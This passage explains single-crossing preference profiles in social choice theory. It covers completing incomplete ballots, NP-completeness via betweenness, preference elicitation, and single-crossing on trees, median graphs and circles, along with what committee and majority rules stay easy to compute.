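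Approval ballots are rankings with two groups of tied alternatives. Suppose voters 1 to 4 approve of {a}, {a, b}, {b} and {b, c}:

| Voter | Approves of | {a, b} | {a, c} | {b, c} | Completed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | a | | abc |
| 2 | a, b | | a | b | abc |
| 3 | b | b | | b | bac |
| 4 | b, c | b | c | | bca |

Voter 2 copies voter 1's preference for a over b, and voter 3 copies voter 2's preference for a over c. On {b, c}, voter 1 has no predecessor, so voter 1 copies voter 2's preference, and voter 4 copies voter 3's. The completed profile is single-crossing and agrees with every ballot.

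To see why the rule always produces rankings, suppose that a completed ballot had a above b, b above c and c above a. Each comparison comes from some voter. Of these voters, take the one the rule consults first, and suppose that this voter ranks a above b. If the voter ties c with a, they rank c above b, and if they tie c with b, they rank a above c. In both cases the rule would have copied that opinion, which contradicts the cycle. The voter must therefore rank all three alternatives without ties, and the rule copies this ranking, which has no cycle. The argument fails for a voter who, like voter 2 in the first example, compares c with b but says nothing about a.

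If every voter ties the same two alternatives, the program can treat them as one and break the tie the same way on every ballot at the end.

### Why finding the order is hard

If the voter order is unknown, the problem is NP-complete even for rankings with ties. Elkind and colleagues prove this by encoding the betweenness problem, which is to decide whether a set of items can be lined up to satisfy every demand in a list of the form "y must stand between x and z". Jaroslav Opatrny proved the betweenness problem NP-complete in 1979.

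The proof uses the rankings abc, bac and cba, which are single-crossing only if bac is in the middle. It builds the ballots as follows:

1. Each item becomes a voter.
2. Each demand gets three alternatives of its own. For the demand that y stand between x and z, voter x ranks them abc, voter y ranks them bac and voter z ranks them cba. Everyone else ties them.
3. All voters rank the sets of three in the same order, so comparisons between different sets never switch.

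A single-crossing order of the voters puts y between x and z for every demand, so it solves the betweenness problem. Conversely, an order that satisfies every demand shows how to fill the blanks. If x comes before z, voters before x get abc, voters between x and z get bac, and voters after z get cba.

Elkind and colleagues adapted the proof to ballots with independent pairs, meaning that each alternative lacks a comparison with at most one other. The results for different ballots are:

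| Ballots | Voter order given | Voter order unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ballots | polynomial | polynomial |
| Top alternatives only | polynomial | open in 2015 |
| Rankings with ties | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Independent pairs | polynomial if every pair is compared by someone | NP-complete |
| Any missing comparisons | open in 2015 | NP-complete |

When ballots rank only the top alternatives, the test is easy if one voter gives a full ranking and is known to stand at an end of the line. If voter i agrees with this end voter on some pair and voter j disagrees, i must stand closer to that end. Sorting the voters by these requirements either gives a valid order or reveals a contradiction.

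Ties are easier to handle when testing for single-peakedness than for single-crossing. Fitzsimmons and Lackner, in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, test rankings with ties for single-peakedness in O(m²n) steps by using the consecutive ones problem. The matrix for an axis has a column for each set of a voter's k best alternatives. If a tie makes that set ambiguous, the column can be left out, because alternatives within a tied group can join the interval one at a time. In the voter-by-pair matrix used for single-crossing, a tie leaves a blank in a column that also records other voters' preferences, so the column can't be left out.

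### Finding an order for approval ballots

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer showed that the test is easy for approval ballots even if the order is unknown. In the example above, voter 1 prefers a to b, and voters 3 and 4 prefer b to a, so voter 1 cannot come between voters 3 and 4. The statements "1 comes before 3" and "1 comes before 4" are therefore either both true or both false. On {a, c}, voter 4 cannot come between voters 1 and 2, so the same holds for "1 comes before 4" and "2 comes before 4". All three statements are true in five orders, including 1, 2, 3, 4, and all three are false in the reversals of those orders. No other order is possible.

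If a group contains both "i comes before j" and "j comes before i", no order exists. Otherwise the program must choose, for each group, whether its statements are all true or all false. Choices for different groups can together put 1 before 2, 2 before 3 and 3 before 1, and avoiding such cycles is the hard part for general ballots.

With approval ballots, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer proved that a good choice always exists unless a single group already contains a circle. They showed that whenever three groups can clash, they involve three separate sets of voters, A, B and C. One group places A relative to B, another B relative to C, and the third C relative to A. The program can number the voters and, in each group, put first the set containing the lowest-numbered voter. This cannot create a circle, because the three sets are then ordered by their lowest numbers. Part of the proof is a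 computer check of many small cases.

The resulting order is what the fast committee algorithms for approval ballots need. Majority voting benefits less, because the ballots may not determine a winner. Suppose three voters vote abc, two reveal only that b is their favourite, and four reveal only that c is theirs. Counting only the stated comparisons, a beats b by three to two, b beats c by five to four, and c beats a by four to three, which is a cycle. Two ways of completing the ballots are:

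| | The three voters | The two voters | The four voters | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First completion | abc | bac | cba | bac |
| Second completion | abc | bac | cab | abc |

Both profiles are single-crossing, the second when the two voters come first in the order. Each has a representative voter, but b wins in one and a in the other. A program that returns only one completion therefore finds a possible winner, who may not be the true one.

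Voters may also be truly indifferent, so that no hidden ranking exists. For this case Elkind and colleagues define weakly single-crossing profiles, in which voters along the line may change from preferring a to being indifferent to preferring b, but not back. Recognising these profiles is again a consecutive ones problem, so a program can do it in polynomial time. For each ordered pair (a, b), one column marks the voters who prefer a to b, and a second column marks everyone else. If the ones in every column are consecutive, the supporters of a and the supporters of b are at opposite ends of the line.

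### Asking voters fewer questions

An organiser who asks voters to compare two alternatives at a time can use the single-crossing property to ask fewer questions. Dey and Misra (2016), in *Preference Elicitation For Single Crossing Domain*, studied six versions of this task, depending on whether the organiser knows the voter order and can return to earlier voters. In all but one version, the number of questions their methods use is within a constant factor of the minimum.

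The organiser can ask fewer questions because many voters must share rankings. Suppose the organiser already knows some voters' rankings and has put them in single-crossing order. For a new voter, the organiser picks two alternatives whose order switches near the middle of this list and asks which one the voter prefers. The answer rules out about half of the list. After a few such questions one ranking remains, and the organiser checks it by asking the voter to compare each pair of neighbouring alternatives in it. If the check fails, the voter has a new ranking, which the organiser must find by ordinary sorting.

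With 10 alternatives, the list never has more than 46 rankings, so searching it takes at most six questions and checking the result takes nine. Sorting 10 alternatives from scratch takes 22 questions in the worst case. For 1,000 voters, the total is about 16,000 questions instead of 22,000. The reduction grows with the number of alternatives, provided there are enough voters. With 100 alternatives, a voter whose ranking is on the list answers at most 112 questions instead of 525, but up to 4,951 voters may have a ranking not yet on the list.

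Dey (2018), in *Recognizing and Eliciting Weakly Single Crossing Profiles on Trees*, elicits the voters' preferences with a total of O(mn + min(m², n) · m log m) questions when the voters arrive in an unknown order. The bound holds for trees as well as lines.

### Voters on a tree

A tree is a network in which exactly one path joins any two points, so a line is a tree without branches. A profile is single-crossing on a tree if its voters can be placed on the tree's points, one per point, so that the voters along every path are in single-crossing order. Equivalently, for any two alternatives on which voters disagree, cutting one link of the tree separates the voters who prefer one from those who prefer the other.

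Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko (2015), in *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences*, give the example of four voters with the rankings acbd, abcd, abdc and bacd. In a tree with abcd at the centre, linked to each of the others, the outer rankings acbd, abdc and bacd differ from the centre by one swap each, on {b, c}, {c, d} and {a, b} respectively, so each link separates the voters on one pair. The profile is not single-crossing on a line, because the three outer voters form a gamma configuration.

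The representative voter theorem for lines also holds for trees. Gabrielle Demange proved it for a wider class of networks, and the argument for trees is short.

*Proof.* Suppose the number of voters is odd. Start at any voter. If one of the branches leading away from this voter contains more than half of all voters, step into it, and repeat. The walk never turns back, because the part it leaves behind contains fewer than half of the voters, so it ends at a voter v whose branches all contain fewer than half. Suppose v prefers a to b. The voters who prefer b all lie beyond a single link, so they are all in one branch of v and form a minority. The majority therefore agrees with v on every pair. ∎

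The example has four voters, an even number, but each branch of abcd contains only one of them, so the same argument applies and abcd is the majority ranking.

Deleting a voter can destroy the property on a tree, though not on a line. Without the abcd voter, the other three would have to stand on a tree with three points, which is a line, and their gamma configuration rules that out. The majority ranking is still abcd, but no remaining voter holds it. Clearwater and colleagues proved that deletion never creates a majority cycle, since the rankings of such a profile cannot produce one however many voters hold each ranking.

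Dey therefore studies all profiles that become single-crossing on a tree after adding voters. The smallest set of rankings to add is unique and consists of every majority ranking of three voters that the profile does not already contain. In the example, taking the majority ranking of the three outer voters recovers abcd. A program can add these rankings and then test the enlarged profile.

The test for trees, by Clearwater and colleagues, does not use the consecutive ones property. After merging identical ballots, it links two rankings if no other ranking in the profile lies between them in Kemeny's sense. If the profile is single-crossing on a tree, these links form that tree, so the test only has to check that the links form a tree and that each pair of candidates switches order across at most one link. Finding the links takes O(m²n³) steps, far more than the fastest tests for a line.

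A tree does not allow more different rankings than a line, because no pair switches at two links.

Choosing a committee under the Chamberlin-Courant rule also stays easy on trees. In a best committee, the member liked least by a voter at the tip of a branch serves exactly the voters on the far side of some link. A program can therefore work through the links as it works through the cut points of a line. Clearwater and colleagues published an algorithm based on this, but Constantinescu and Elkind later pointed out a problem with it and gave another that takes O(nmk) steps, the same as their method for a line.

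Demange's theorem covers median graphs, networks where, for any three points, exactly one point lies on a shortest path between each pair. Trees, squares and grids are all median graphs. The delta configuration abcd, abdc, badc, bacd fits on a square, so the theorem covers it. Recognition takes polynomial time for all median graphs. Constantinescu and Elkind have a polynomial-time algorithm for committees on grids, which is correct if a conjecture about the best committees holds.

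### Voters on a circle

On some issues the far left and the far right oppose a change that the centre supports, so support switches twice along the political line. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer give the Weimar Republic as an example. They call a profile two-crossing if its voters can be ordered so that the preference between any two alternatives switches at most twice. Joining the ends of the line gives an equivalent condition: the voters can be arranged in a circle so that, for any two alternatives, the supporters of each form a single arc.

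Such profiles arise, for example, when voters and alternatives have positions on a circle and voters prefer alternatives that are nearer along it. The two points equally far from alternatives a and b are opposite each other, so they divide the circle into a half where voters prefer a and a half where voters prefer b.

Recognizing two-crossing profiles requires only one change to the matrix. For an arbitrary voter w, the matrix has one column for each pair of alternatives, with a 1 for every voter who disagrees with w on that pair. The profile is two-crossing if and only if this matrix has the consecutive ones property.

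*Proof.* If the voters sit in a suitable circle, cut it next to w. For each pair, the voters who disagree with w occupy an arc that does not contain w, so the cut leaves it in one piece and it becomes an interval. Conversely, if the voters who disagree with w form an interval on every pair, joining the ends of the line makes both this interval and the rest of the line into arcs. ∎

The method applies a 1971 result by Tucker. It takes O(nm²) steps, like the matrix test for a line, but needs only one column for each pair, since negated columns add no constraints on a circle.

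For the delta configuration, let w be the voter with abcd. All voters agree on the pairs other than {a, b} and {c, d}, so two columns remain:

| | {a, b} | {c, d} |
|---|---|---|
| abcd | 0 | 0 |
| abdc | 0 | 1 |
| badc | 1 | 1 |
| bacd | 1 | 0 |

The ones are consecutive in both columns, so the profile is two-crossing. If we add a third pair, {e, f}, on which abcd and badc prefer e and the other two voters prefer f, the new column has its ones at abdc and bacd. Every two of the voters abdc, bacd and badc would then have to be neighbours, which is impossible on a line, so the new profile is not two-crossing.

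#### Why every majority pattern returns

Every profile with three alternatives is two-crossing, including Condorcet's. The hexagon of rankings serves as the circle, because the rankings that place a above b occupy three successive corners, and the same holds for every other pair.

For more alternatives, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer construct a similar circle. They take a maximal chain from a ranking to its reversal, then list the reversals of these rankings in the same order, which leads back to the start. Every pair of alternatives switches once in each half, so the circle is two-crossing.

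This circle makes it possible to adjust the vote on one pair without affecting the others. Suppose two neighbouring rankings of the chain differ only in that the first has a directly above b and the second has b directly above a. The reversal of the second ranking is also on the circle. It has a directly above b, like the first ranking, but orders every other pair the opposite way. Adding one voter with the first ranking and one with this reversal therefore raises the lead of a over b by two votes and leaves the margins on all other pairs unchanged. The new voters can sit next to voters with the same rankings, so no new switches appear.

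With three alternatives, adding the rankings cab and abc raises the lead of a over b by two votes. The other margins stay the same, because c is above both a and b in one ranking and below both in the other. Repeating such steps can give a two-crossing profile any set of majority margins that are all even or all odd. Two-crossing profiles therefore need not have a representative voter or a majority winner. Rules that use only the majority margins are also as hard to compute on them as on unrestricted profiles, so the Kemeny, Slater, Banks and ranked pairs rules remain NP-hard.

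#### What remains easy to compute

Young's rule stays easy to compute because it depends on which voters to remove, and the voters still have a useful arrangement. Suppose the organiser wants to keep s voters so that x is unbeaten. For every rival y, at least half of the kept voters must prefer x to y. If the supporters of x form an interval of the line, this condition limits how many voters to keep from that interval. If they occupy both ends, the supporters of y form an interval, and the organiser can require that at most half of the kept voters come from it. Fulkerson and Gross proved a property of consecutive ones matrices which implies that linear programs with such constraints have whole-number solutions whenever they have any. Trying each value of s then gives the score in polynomial time.

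The Chamberlin-Courant rule also stays easy to compute, although a committee member's voters no longer have to form one block. Suppose that four voters, in line order, have the representatives a, b, a and b. If each preferred their own representative to the other, the pair would switch three times, which is impossible here. So at least one of them prefers the other representative, and reassigning that voter does not increase dissatisfaction. Repeating this gives a best assignment in which no two members alternate in this way. One member's voters may surround another's, but then all of the inner member's voters sit in a single gap between the outer member's voters. A dynamic programme can choose an outer member, solve each gap separately and combine the results. The argument fails on profiles that allow three switches.
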